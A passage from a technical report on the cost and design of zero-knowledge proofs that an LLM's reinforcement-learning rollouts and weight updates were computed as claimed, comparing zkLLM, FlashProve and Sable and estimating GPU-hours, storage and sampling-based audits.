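*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that unlikely words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning, and that ordinary GRPO training gradually suppresses them until performance stops improving and then collapses. Making all unlikely tokens more common led to an even faster collapse, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. The paper's method protects unlikely tokens from this suppression but treats those below 2% of the top token's probability as noise.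 It raised the average score of Qwen3-14B-Base on five math benchmarks to 60.17%, 2.66 points better than earlier methods.

Their cutoff is about 160 times higher than Sable's floor, so the tokens they protect would all remain available. Removing the least likely tokens may even help. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) argues that the generating and training software differ most on these tokens, and that the errors add up over a rollout. It therefore excludes these tokens from the training objective.

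The floor matters more at positions that recur in many rollouts, such as the first token of an answer. Without the floor, and with 1,024 rollouts per step, a token with a probability of 1 in 16,384 would be sampled about once every 16 steps, or about 60 times in 1,000 steps. If it led to a much better strategy, the updates could make it common. Under Sable's rule, it would never be sampled unless updates from other contexts raised its probability above the floor. Finer weights would lower the floor, but with 65,536 in place of 4,096, the total over the vocabulary could exceed Sable's prime. The prover would then have to sum the weights in blocks, as it already does for long attention sums.

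The weight update must also account for tokens that the sampler excludes. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes and found that 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler ignored such effects of the sampler in the update. It also measured the policy's entropy, which is how random its choices are, after 300-step runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The final entropy was 3.63 when the sampler used top-p 0.95 and top-k 512 but the update did not fully correct for them. It was 0.69 with a top-p of 1.0, and 0.54 with restricted sampling and a corrected update.

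The correction is to calculate the update's probabilities at the sampling temperature, over only the tokens that the sampler could have drawn. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this option, but its own experiments take the simpler one of sampling at temperature 1.0 with top-p and top-k turned off. In a provable training run, the simpler option also means that the proof needs no threshold. Sable's floor would remain, so an exact correction would still have to exclude the tokens with zero weight. The trainer can identify these tokens from the integer logits, and the update proof would have to use the same set.

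## Committing to new weights after every update

A company that serves a finished model commits to its weights once and uses that commitment for every reply. In reinforcement learning, the weights change after every step. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, points out that changing any parameter voids a FlashProve commitment, and the same is true of any other secure commitment. A trainer therefore has to compute a new commitment after every step.

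### What one commitment costs

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 531 seconds to commit to LLaMA-2-7B and 986 seconds to commit to LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. Committing to the larger model after each of 1,000 updates would take 11.4 days on one GPU. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve commits to Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, in about 39 minutes. That is about 13 times faster per weight than zkLLM on LLaMA-2-13B, although FlashProve works with compressed 4-bit weights. Committing to Maverick 1,000 times would still take 27 days.

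Lim and Yong calculate that the 70 billion weights of Llama-2-70B take up 2.24 TB in their proof system's number format. They kept peak memory use to about 387 GB by storing the weights on disk and committing to them in batches.

The commitment's share of the work depends on how many rollouts the trainer proves. With LLaMA-2-13B, zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove the model's computation on a text of 2,048 tokens, slightly less than it takes to commit to the weights. The commitment is therefore more than half of the work if the trainer proves one rollout per step, but it adds only about one second per rollout if the trainer proves all 1,024.

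The bigger problem is the delay, because the trainer can't generate rollouts until it has published the commitment and received the random value R_k. More GPUs would shorten the delay by working on different parts of the weights at the same time. If the work split perfectly across 100 GPUs, it would take about ten seconds instead of 986.

The trainer could also publish an ordinary salted hash of the weights first and compute the more complicated commitment while the policy generates rollouts. Anyone can confirm that both refer to the same model if the weights are public, but if they are secret, the trainer has to prove it. For 13 billion one-byte weights, this proof would cover about 200 million runs of the hash function BLAKE3. At the speeds that Solberg reports, that would take roughly four to ten minutes, but generation would no longer have to wait for it.

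### Committing only to the change

zkLLM's commitments have a property that could make most of this work unnecessary. They use a scheme called Hyrax, a variant of the Pedersen commitment. For a row of two weights, w₁ and w₂, such a commitment has the form

C = w₁ · G₁ + w₂ · G₂ + r · H.

G₁, G₂ and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, where adding points is easy but working backward from a sum is infeasible. The number r, called the blinder, is a secret random value that hides the weights. Hyrax arranges the weights in a large grid and commits to each row this way, which keeps the commitment for LLaMA-2-13B down to 11 MB.

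Suppose an update changes the weights from (3, 5) to (3, 6). The prover can commit to the new weights without starting again by adding G₂ to the old commitment. More generally, the commitment to W plus the commitment to a change Δ is a commitment to W + Δ. The work then depends on how many weights changed, not on the model's size.

But adding G₂ alone would reveal the change. An outsider could subtract the old commitment from the new one, get G₂, and conclude that the second weight had risen by one. The prover therefore has to add a fresh blinder to every row, including rows that stayed the same. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving training itself, also blinds each row, because rounded weights have few possible values and are easy to guess. Like the salts, the blinders should come from a committed key so that the trainer can't use them to steer the seed.

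An additive commitment shows that the new weights equal the old ones plus Δ, but not that Δ is the correct update for the rollouts and scores.

#### Why hash trees are harder to update

Sable and FlashProve commit to the weights by encoding them and building a hash tree over the result. Sable's prover uses a Reed–Solomon code, which treats a list of n numbers as points on a polynomial and adds n more points from the same polynomial. For the weights 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 2x and the encoded list is 3, 5, 7, 9. The encoding spreads an error in one weight over many entries, so a few random checks can find it.

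The encoding does the same to a legitimate change. If the second weight becomes 6, the line is 3 + 3x and the encoded list is 3, 6, 9, 12, so three of the four entries change. In general, changing one weight changes more than half of the encoded list, and changing many scattered weights changes nearly all of it. The prover could update the encoding by adding the encoded change, but the hash of a sum is not the sum of the hashes, so the prover has to hash the new list.

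Removing the code would not help much. If each hash covered a block of 64 unencoded weights and 1% of the weights changed at random, about 47% of the blocks would contain at least one change. The proof's spot checks also depend on the code.

Hash trees are still attractive because the proofs built on them are fast. Solberg reports that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as much proving time per parameter and token as Sable. If the trainer proves every rollout, this difference matters far more than a faster commitment. Razzaq reports that Anthropic also says FlashProve is secure against quantum computers because it relies on hash functions, whereas a large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve assumption behind zkLLM's commitments.

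### How many weights change in a step

Committing to the change saves work only if most weights stay the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how many do in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Miahi and Belilovsky trained each model on math problems with GRPO for 400 steps and compared the weights before and after every step in BF16, the 16-bit format the models compute in. On average, about 99% of the weights were identical before and after a step, and even in the worst steps more than 98% were.

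About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but most changes were too small to alter the weights after rounding to BF16. An update must be at least roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical update at the learning rate in these experiments is around 0.000003. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes add up, so this weight would reach a new BF16 value after about 26 steps in the same direction.

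If an update changes 1% of LLaMA-2-13B's weights, committing to only those weights would take about 10 seconds instead of 986, or 2.7 hours instead of 11.4 days over 1,000 steps. This estimate assumes that the time is proportional to the number of changed weights. Sun and colleagues did not test such updates.

The sparsity depends on the learning rate and the number format. A higher learning rate would change more weights, but rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. They expect even more updates to disappear in rounding with coarser formats. Sable's 8-bit integers are coarser, but its conversion program rotates the weights before rounding them. This spreads each change over thousands of weights but also makes the individual changes smaller, so most of them may still disappear in rounding. However, if a single change makes the program choose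 a different scaling factor, all the integers that share this factor change. Without measurements on a rotated integer model, the 99% is only a rough guide.

Miahi and Belilovsky worked on the related problem of reducing network traffic. They cite a run spread over distant locations in which sending a new version of a 32-billion-weight model to the generating machines took 14 minutes on average. A trainer could compute a commitment during that transfer. Their own method sends only the changed weights, which shrinks the update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to 140 MB. Computing a full commitment would then take longer than sending the update.

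### Training small adapters instead

A trainer can also guarantee in advance that most weights stay fixed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. One MLP matrix in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 × 13,824 entries, or about 71 million. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (5,120 + 13,824) entries, or about 303,000.

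Adapters of this rank on all the matrices in the model's layers would have about 63 million entries, 0.5% of the model. The trainer commits to the base weights once and to the adapters at every step. At zkLLM's speed, committing to the adapters would take about five seconds per step. This also works with hash trees, because the adapters can have their own small trees.

The proof then has to include two more thin matrix multiplications for each adapter. The trainer also can't merge the adapters into the base weights to speed up generation, as developers often do, because the merged matrices would need a full commitment. LoRA also limits the training itself, because a rank-16 adapter can only change a matrix by the product of two such thin matrices. Some developers will accept this limit for a small training run but not for their main one.

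### Generating rollouts from fewer versions

The trainer can make fewer commitments by updating the generating model only every eighth step. A run of 1,000 steps then needs 125 commitments for generation, which zkLLM could compute in 1.4 days instead of 11.4. But seven of every eight updates use rollouts from older weights, and the trainer has to state this in its claim. The update proof also has to connect each committed version to the next across eight updates.

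The savings from additive updates and fewer versions partly combine. Miahi and Belilovsky found that over 98% of BF16 weights were still identical after eight steps, presumably because many of the changes affected the same weights or canceled out. One additive update covering eight steps would therefore take at most about 20 seconds, compared with 80 for eight separate ones. When they generated new rollouts only every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same in each step.

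### Sharing the work on the weights

All rollouts from one version of the model can use the same commitment, and a single proof can cover several of them. A joint proof takes less work than separate proofs because it processes the weights only once. In the earlier example of an MLP matrix in Qwen2.5-32B, the prover's sumcheck work grows with the size of its two inputs, about 141.6 million weights and 43.5 million numbers from the rollout. For four rollouts, separate proofs process about 4 × 185 = 740 million numbers for this matrix, while a joint proof processes about 141.6 + 4 × 43.5 = 315.6 million.

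The table compares the time for one text with the time for a batch.

| System and model | Batch | One text | Whole batch | Per text in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 texts of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 253 s | 63 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 59 s | about 221 s | 9 s |
| Lim and Yong, TinyLlama-1.1B | 12 short requests | about 99 s | 181.9 s | 15 s |

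Sable's proof for four sequences takes 2.74 times as long as its proof for one. If the time is a fixed amount plus an equal amount per sequence, the fixed amount is about 39 seconds and each sequence adds about 53. Larger batches could therefore reduce the time per sequence to about 53 seconds at best. Memory limits the batch size before that point, since Solberg's GPU could not handle a sequence of about 32,000 tokens and would probably also fail on eight sequences of 4,096 tokens.

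The savings in Lim and Yong's tests are larger because the texts were so short. When they doubled the context from 8 to 16 tokens, the proving time for TinyLlama rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. At that rate, each token adds about half a second, and the tokens would take more time than the fixed work beyond around 170 tokens. Training rollouts often have thousands of tokens, so their savings would be much smaller.

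Rollouts in a joint proof usually have different lengths, which Sable's batched relation does not allow. Lim and Yong concatenate requests into one sequence and mask attention so that each token attends only to earlier tokens from its own request. A training system could do the same with rollouts if they all come from the same weights.

### How often a commitment can be used

For a closed model, the number of proofs per commitment also affects secrecy. About 19,000 Sable proofs reveal enough to reconstruct the weights. A trainer that generates 1,024 rollouts per step and proves each one separately would reach this number in 19 steps. Mellum 2's training, which generates about 6,100 rollouts per step including discarded ones, would reach it in just over three. Proving four rollouts at a time would extend the 19 steps to about 74, assuming that each joint proof reveals as much about the weights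 as a proof for one rollout.

These figures assume the weights are fixed. Because training changes the weights, an attacker could not simply combine the equations from different steps. But if 99% of the weights stay the same at each update, the earlier proofs still reveal a great deal, so the updates are not reliable protection. Using one version of the weights for longer makes the leak worse, because all the proofs made with that version apply to exactly the same weights.

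FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but only for a limited number of uses. Solberg puts the maximum at 688,127 batches, which at 24 requests per batch gives about 16.5 million requests. For a provider, the 39 minutes of preparation therefore amount to about 0.14 milliseconds per request. A trainer with 1,024 rollouts per step needs 43 batches before the weights change, which is 0.006% of the limit, and pays about 2.3 seconds per rollout. (The comparison is hypothetical for long rollouts, because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request.)

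*FlashProve-Next* removes the limit on reusing a commitment, but each new commitment needs a setup proof. For Qwen3-0.6B, this proof covers 8.67 billion values, compared with 5.25 billion for a proof of one reply at the paper's default security level. A provider creates the setup proof once per model, but a trainer would need one for every committed version. Unlimited reuse helps little when a trainer replaces the commitment after 43 batches, so FlashProve's limited commitment suits training better.

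## Adding up the cost of one training step

Proving the forward pass takes more GPU time than everything else a provable rollout requires. The cost of a training step therefore depends mostly on how quickly a prover can process a given number of tokens for a model of a given size. Provers have recently become much faster. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. By November, FlashProve needed 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, and Sable needed 41 to 50 times as much.

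### Published proving times

| | zkLLM | zkGPT | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-2-13B | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Text | 2,048 tokens | – | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Hardware | one A100 GPU | 16-core CPU | one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
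| Proving time | 803 s | 21.8 s | 223 s | 92.5 s |
| Proof size | under 200 kB | – | 18.8 MB per text | 141 MB |
| Verification | 1 to 3 s | – | 21 s per text on one CPU thread | 18.8 s on one CPU core |
| Zero-knowledge | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checks every token choice | no | no | optional, with a looser test | yes |
| Checks random sampling | no | no | no | yes |

Solberg notes that zkGPT's published result comes without a token count, so its speed per token is unknown. DeepProve also covers every generated token.

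FlashProve's proofs are much smaller than Sable's, largely because each one covers only 1,024 tokens. Per token, a FlashProve proof takes up about 18 kB, while a Sable proof takes up about 35 kB for a text of 4,096 tokens and 22 kB for one of 16,384.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a system from Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, proved 53 tokens per second in early tests with Gemma 4 31B on one H100, for a single text of about 16,000 tokens. Sable proves a text of that length at 41 tokens per second with a model of similar size. noze's page also cites a 2025 preprint whose system needed 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. That is about 6,000 times as long as Sable takes on its GPU, for a model a quarter of the size.

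### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

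FlashProve works in two phases, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), the most detailed press account of the technical report. In the offline phase, the provider commits to the weights. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of data from this phase, and each client downloads about 6 MB once. In the online phase, the prover records the model's computation for a request and proves it. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

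The provider sends its reply first and produces the proof later, on separate hardware. A chat user may therefore read a manipulated reply before the proof exposes it. Late proofs are less of a problem in training, where no user is waiting for an answer, but an auditor would still discover cheating late.

#### How it reaches 110 tokens per second

Llama 4 Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights to process any given token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers uses one of 128 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. FlashProve's work grows with the number of weights each token uses, not the total number.

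The weights take up about 232 GB, far more than fits on the GPU, so they stay in the computer's main memory and the prover loads them onto the GPU piece by piece. According to Pogorelec, one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of main memory are enough.

Batching provides the rest of the speedup, from 17.6 tokens per second for a single request to 110 for a batch of 24. Larger batches help little. Razzaq reports 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, a size that is unreliable on 80 GB cards according to the project's guide.

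These speeds count every token in the 1,024-token window, although the default policy checks only one. The team also tested checking every reply token and found no measurable difference in proving time. This makes sense because the proof already covers the forward pass at every position. Counting only reply tokens, the speed in that test was 39.1 tokens per second, a figure presumably lowered by prompts filling much of each window. Training rollouts usually have short prompts, so most of the proving work would go into reply tokens.

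#### What the 70 to 95 times refers to

To compare proving with ordinary inference, the team ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as reading the same text with vLLM, and about 94 times as long at the highest load tested. The 72-fold figure implies that vLLM reads about 7,900 tokens per second on each GPU.

A language model can read text much faster than it can generate it, because it processes all positions together when reading but has to generate tokens one at a time. A rollout consists mostly of generated tokens, so the ratio of the time needed to prove it to the time needed to produce it is lower than 72.

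The only earlier proof for Maverick came from an open-source system called VerInf. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, and the proof was 93.6 GB. Verifying it took 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores. FlashProve proves tokens more than 5,000 times as fast, but it ran on an H100, which is much more powerful, and 孙 points out that the two tests also proved different tasks.

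#### Accuracy and trust in the code

Solberg reports that the most likely token differs between FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Both rates are lower than the 13.7% for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, but the comparison is between different models. The team also did not run task benchmarks such as MMLU or GSM8K.

Anthropic's Claude helped build the system. Because its design choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++, which gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code, so someone has to compare them by hand.

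One of Anthropic's proposed uses resembles the completeness claim for rollouts. Before releasing software, a provider could prove that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens per second, this would take about 2.5 GPU-hours. Such proofs show that a computation took place, but they cannot rule out that the provider's other chips were training a different model.

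### From model size and length to proving time

Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text:

time = rate × parameters × tokens

zkLLM's 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters (the model's weights) and 2,048 tokens works out to 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. Sable's rate on Qwen2.5-32B is 0.69 picoseconds for one text of 4,096 tokens, 0.48 for four such texts in one proof, and 0.75 for one text of 16,384 tokens.

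Better hardware explains part of the difference. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100 that Sun and colleagues used, and they run at a higher clock speed. zkLLM also hides the weights, while Sable does not. But FlashProve hides them too, and its rate is 0.56 for the weights each token uses. Making a proof zero-knowledge therefore doesn't have to slow it down much, at least for short texts.

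The formula works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Sable's rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B is between 3.4 and 6.3 per weight in use, because attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights take the same amount of work no matter how few experts a token uses. Architecture also matters among ordinary models of the same size. Qwen3-32B has 64 attention heads per layer instead of Qwen2.5-32B's 40, and Sable takes 32% longer to prove 4,096 tokens for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B, and 68% longer to prove 16,384.

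#### An estimate of 41 days

The formula counts each token once. Ong and colleagues arrived at a far higher cost for cryptographic proofs in 2025, when they put a reply of 2,000 tokens at 23 days of proving and 18 days of validation. These numbers match zkLLM's two timings for LLaMA-2-13B, each multiplied by 2,000:

- 986 s × 2,000 = 22.8 days
- 803 s × 2,000 = 18.6 days

If that is where they come from, the estimate contains three mistakes. The 803 seconds already cover a text of 2,048 tokens, so they should not be multiplied by the number of tokens. The 986 seconds are for committing to the weights, which the prover does once per model, not once per token. The 803 seconds are also proving time, not validation time, which is 1 to 3 seconds.

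A causal model needs only one teacher-forced pass over the finished text. Multiplying by the number of tokens would be right if the prover ran the whole model again for each new token. With zkLLM, a reply of about 2,000 tokens therefore takes 16 minutes to commit to the weights, 13 minutes to prove and a few seconds to verify. Proving the token choices as well would add little. The mistake makes full proofs look about 2,000 times further from practical use than they were. But half an hour per reply would still have been too slow in 2025 for a network that buys rollouts from strangers' machines, so the mistake doesn't undermine the case for checks that needed less computation at that time.

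### One step with 4,096 rollouts

This example uses one training step of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights, with 256 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 8,000 tokens per rollout. Mellum 2's training used the same numbers of prompts and rollouts. The rollout length is an assumption, about twice the median length reached by the Qwen3-4B run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and well below Mellum 2's length caps.

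The step has 4,096 rollouts and 32.8 million tokens. At zkLLM's rate, the proofs would take

30.2 × 10⁻¹² × 32.5 × 10⁹ × 32.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 32 million seconds,

or about 8,900 GPU-hours. At Sable's rate of 0.75, they would take about 220 GPU-hours, or 195 seconds per rollout. Solberg uses a public price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU, which makes about $550 for the step and 13.5 cents per rollout.

Sable's best rate, 0.48, would reduce the total to 142 GPU-hours, or about $355. But Solberg measured that rate with four texts of 4,096 tokens in one proof, and four rollouts of 8,000 tokens would probably not fit in the GPU's memory.

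Several things move the total up or down:

- **Discarded rollouts.** If the trainer generates 1.5 times as many rollouts as it uses, as Mellum 2's did, and proves them all, the step takes about 330 GPU-hours and costs about $830.
- **Prompts.** A 500-token prompt for every rollout adds about 6%.
- **Token choices and commitment.** Proving temperature and top-p sampling adds about 2%, and renewing the weight commitment takes less than one GPU-hour even at zkLLM's speed.
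- **The model.** Qwen3-32B would take between 270 and 370 GPU-hours. Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 150, although it uses only a tenth as many weights per token.

Proving a training step costs much less in a smaller experiment. The late steps in the Qwen3-4B run had about four million tokens each. At a rate of 0.75, proving one would take 3.3 GPU-hours and cost about $8. The true figures are probably higher, because Solberg measured the rate on a model eight times as large, and attention and the vocabulary account for a larger share of the computation in a small model.

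#### Compared with generating the rollouts

At the integer model's speed of 428.5 tokens per second in batches of 32, generating the 4,096 rollouts takes about 21 GPU-hours, and proving them takes about ten times as long.

This ratio is well below Sable's published overhead of 41 to 50 because the published tests used long prompts and only 16 generated tokens, so they mostly compare proving with processing the prompt. A trainer that worked on hundreds of rollouts at once would generate more tokens per second on the same GPU, which would raise the ratio again. Solberg's overhead for 4,096 tokens is about 90 when compared with a standard 8-bit model instead of the integer model. The overhead in training is probably between 10 and 90, depending on how efficiently the trainer generates text.

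### A whole run

Proving a run of 1,000 such steps with Sable would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and cost about $550,000. Proving the discarded rollouts too would raise the cost to about $830,000. At zkLLM's rate, proving the run would take 8.9 million GPU-hours. Generating the rollouts takes about 21,000 GPU-hours, or $53,000.

The work is easy to divide because every rollout has its own proof. If a training step takes ten minutes, about 1,300 GPUs could prove the rollouts as fast as the trainer produces them. The trainer could also use 200 GPUs and finish the proofs in about 46 days, while the training itself would take one week. The trainer would need to keep the tokens and every version of the weights until the proofs are done. At one byte per weight, 1,000 versions of a 32.5-billion-weight model take up 32.5 TB, or much less if the trainer stores only what changed between steps.

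#### Storing the proofs

Sable's proofs are 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens and 345.7 MiB for 16,384, so the proof for an 8,000-token rollout should be about 200 MiB. That makes roughly 860 GB per training step and 860 TB for the run. The rollouts' tokens take up about 74 MB per step, so the proofs are more than 10,000 times as large.

An auditor could check each proof on arrival and then delete it, but nobody could repeat the check later, so everyone else would have to trust the auditor. zkLLM's proofs are small enough to keep, since 4,096 proofs for texts of 2,048 tokens would take up less than 1 GB.

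Solberg proposes to shrink Sable's proofs with recursion. The prover would produce a second, shorter proof that Sable's verifier accepts the first one, and would publish only the second. The first layer of the second proof would take an estimated 10% as long as the main proof, adding about 22 GPU-hours to the training step. The final layers would also make the proof zero-knowledge. So far, Solberg has built only the part that proves the verifier's hash computations, and still lacks the arithmetic and the zero-knowledge layers.

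#### Verifying them

Checking a Sable proof takes 18.8 seconds on one CPU core for 4,096 tokens and 40.2 seconds for 16,384, so a rollout of 8,000 tokens should take about 26 seconds. Checking all 4,096 rollouts of one step would then take 29 core-hours. Two servers with 96 cores each and no GPUs could keep up with a training run that completes a step every ten minutes.

Much of this time is implementation overhead. In the test with 4,096 tokens, the part of the verifier that Solberg had compiled for speed took only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds. Most of the rest went to slower Python code and to passing data to the hash function. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would need a few seconds per proof.

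FlashProve's verifier takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one. An auditor with many proofs should therefore check 24 at once, with one thread each, which is almost 20 times as fast as checking them one at a time with all 24 threads.

### Longer rollouts

The simple formula assumes that a token takes the same work in a long text as in a short one. This fails for attention, where doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Solberg's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B fit the formula

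time in seconds = 39 + 10.1n + 0.72n²,

where n is the length in thousands of tokens. The 39 seconds are the fixed work per proof that the texts in a batch share. The second term is the work that grows with the number of tokens, and the third is for the attention scores. Three timings always fit a formula with three numbers, so the fit proves little by itself. But it puts attention at 48% of the time for 16,384 tokens, and Solberg also describes attention as about half of the work at that length.

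| Tokens | Proving time | Share for attention scores | Picoseconds per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 92.5 s (measured) | 13% | 0.69 |
| 8,000 | 166 s | 28% | 0.64 |
| 16,384 | 397.5 s (measured) | 48% | 0.75 |
| 32,768 | 1,140 s | 67% | 1.07 |
| 40,960 | 1,660 s | 73% | 1.25 |

For 8,000 tokens, the fitted time is 15% lower than the 195 seconds in the worked example, so $550 per step is a cautious estimate. For rollouts of 40,960 tokens, the longest that Mellum 2 allows, the rate rises to 1.25, and each rollout would take 28 minutes and cost about $1.15.

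Uneven rollout lengths also increase proving time. Suppose half the rollouts in a step have 2,000 tokens and the other half have 14,000. The average length is still 8,000, but the average proving time rises from 166 to 192 seconds because attention work grows faster than length. Lengths often vary this much in reinforcement learning, since a model can solve easy problems in a few lines and may use the whole token limit on hard ones.

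The two longest lengths in the table are hypothetical, because Sable cannot fit them into the memory of a 96 GB GPU. One proof covering eight texts of 4,096 tokens did not fit either. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, where attention scores are a negligible part of the work. Their share grows with length, so FlashProve's rate of 0.56 would get worse if it could process longer texts.

### Proving a long rollout in segments

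A trainer could get around the memory limit by cutting a finished rollout into segments and proving each one separately. Each proof must still take the earlier segments into account, because the model computes the logits for each token from all the text before it. If the prover treated tokens 8,193 to 16,384 as a new text, it would get different logits from the ones the model used.

What the later tokens need from the earlier ones is their keys and values. So each proof has to include a commitment to the keys and values of its segment, and the next proofs have to use them as inputs. For a rollout in four segments, with S₁ to S₄ as these commitments, the proof for segment 3 would show that:

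1. the committed weights, applied to the tokens of segment 3 and the keys and values in S₁ and S₂, produce the keys and values in S₃;
2. the logits in segment 3, together with the random numbers, select the recorded tokens.

The verifier then checks that all four proofs use the same weight commitment and the same values of S₁ to S₄. The first segment has no earlier state, so its proof establishes that S₁ is correct. Given a correct S₁, the second proof establishes that S₂ is correct, and so on. The last position of each segment produces the logits for the first token of the next, so the earlier segment's proof has to cover that token too.

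#### What the segments add

The extra commitments are small. For each token, Qwen2.5-32B stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers in each of its 64 layers, or 131,072 numbers in total. In Sable's proof of 4,096 tokens, the prover already commits to about 20 million numbers per token, including the keys and values. The prover would mainly have to commit to the keys and values separately, so that later proofs can refer to that commitment.

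Reusing the earlier state adds a little work. With four segments of 8,192 tokens, the second proof uses the state of one earlier segment, the third uses the states of two, and the fourth uses the states of three. Together, the proofs reuse about 6.4 billion numbers for the whole rollout, around 1% of what the prover has to commit to anyway.

The largest addition is the 39 seconds of fixed work that every proof repeats. Proving 32,768 tokens in four segments instead of one therefore raises the total from about 1,140 to 1,260 seconds, or by 10%. Shorter segments would add more time, and Sable's total would roughly double with 32 segments of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's limit. The prover could save some of this time by combining segments from different rollouts in one proof if they use the same weights.

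Splitting the rollout into four segments does not reduce the number of attention scores, but four GPUs could prove the segments at the same time, because the trainer knows the full text and can compute all the keys and values beforehand. The last segment takes the longest, about 460 seconds compared with 170 for the first, because it compares its 8,192 tokens with all 32,768. The proof for the whole rollout would then be ready in less than eight minutes instead of 21.

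There should also be enough memory. If we extrapolate from Solberg's measurements, the fourth segment would need about 64 GiB on the GPU, compared with 72 GiB for a single text of 16,384 tokens. This estimate is rough because neither Sable nor FlashProve supports segments yet. The rollout would also take up more storage, because it would have four proofs instead of one.

For a closed model, each state commitment needs a random blinder because the keys and values depend on the secret weights. The verifier would learn only that consecutive proofs refer to the same state.

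Segments would also make it possible to prove rollouts that span several versions of the weights and keep the old keys and values. The trainer can cut such a rollout wherever the weights changed, so that each proof uses only one weight commitment and takes the older keys and values from the state commitments. In the earlier example of a 6,000-token rollout from three versions, the proofs would still cover 6,199 positions in total, instead of the 12,597 that recomputing the cache requires. The two additional proofs would add about 78 seconds of fixed work at Sable's speed.

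## Cheaper checks when full proof costs too much

Proving every rollout takes about ten times as much GPU time as generating it, so many trainers and auditors will accept weaker guarantees. The trainer can prove a random subset of the rollouts, or random parts of each rollout's computation. A verifier who has the weights can skip the proofs and rerun the model. The guarantees get weaker roughly in the order listed, except that rerunning an exact integer model is as conclusive as a full proof.

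### Full proofs for a random subset

For this check the auditor needs only the trainer's commitments and the proofs. Suppose a share f of the rollouts is false, meaning that they don't satisfy the relation for their training step. A randomly drawn rollout is genuine with probability 1 − f, so m draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^m. (Drawing without repeats makes a miss slightly less likely.) To push this probability down to α, the auditor needs

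m ≥ ln α / ln(1 − f)

proofs. For f = 1% and α = 1%, this gives ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 = 458.2, so 459 proofs catch the trainer with 99% probability. If 10% of the rollouts are false, 44 proofs are enough.

In the earlier example of a training step with 4,096 rollouts, proving 459 of them would take 25 GPU-hours and cost about $62, compared with $550 for proving all of them. Proving 44 would cost about $6. The trainer still has to commit to the weights after every update and keep the weights and rollouts until the auditor has drawn the subset.

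The number of proofs needed depends on the share of rollouts that are false, not on the total number of rollouts. An auditor could wait until the end of a 1,000-step run and sample 459 of its 4.1 million rollouts, at a total cost of $62. If 1% of the rollouts were false, the auditor would have a 99% chance of detecting it. But 1% of the run is ten steps' worth of rollouts. If the trainer had falsified every rollout in a single step, the chance of detection would be only 37%.

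#### Why the commitment has to come first

A trainer who knew the subset in advance could sample those 459 rollouts honestly and produce the other 3,637 by any method. So before the auditor draws the subset, the trainer has to publish a commitment to every rollout on the list, such as the root hash of a Merkle tree over all the token sequences.

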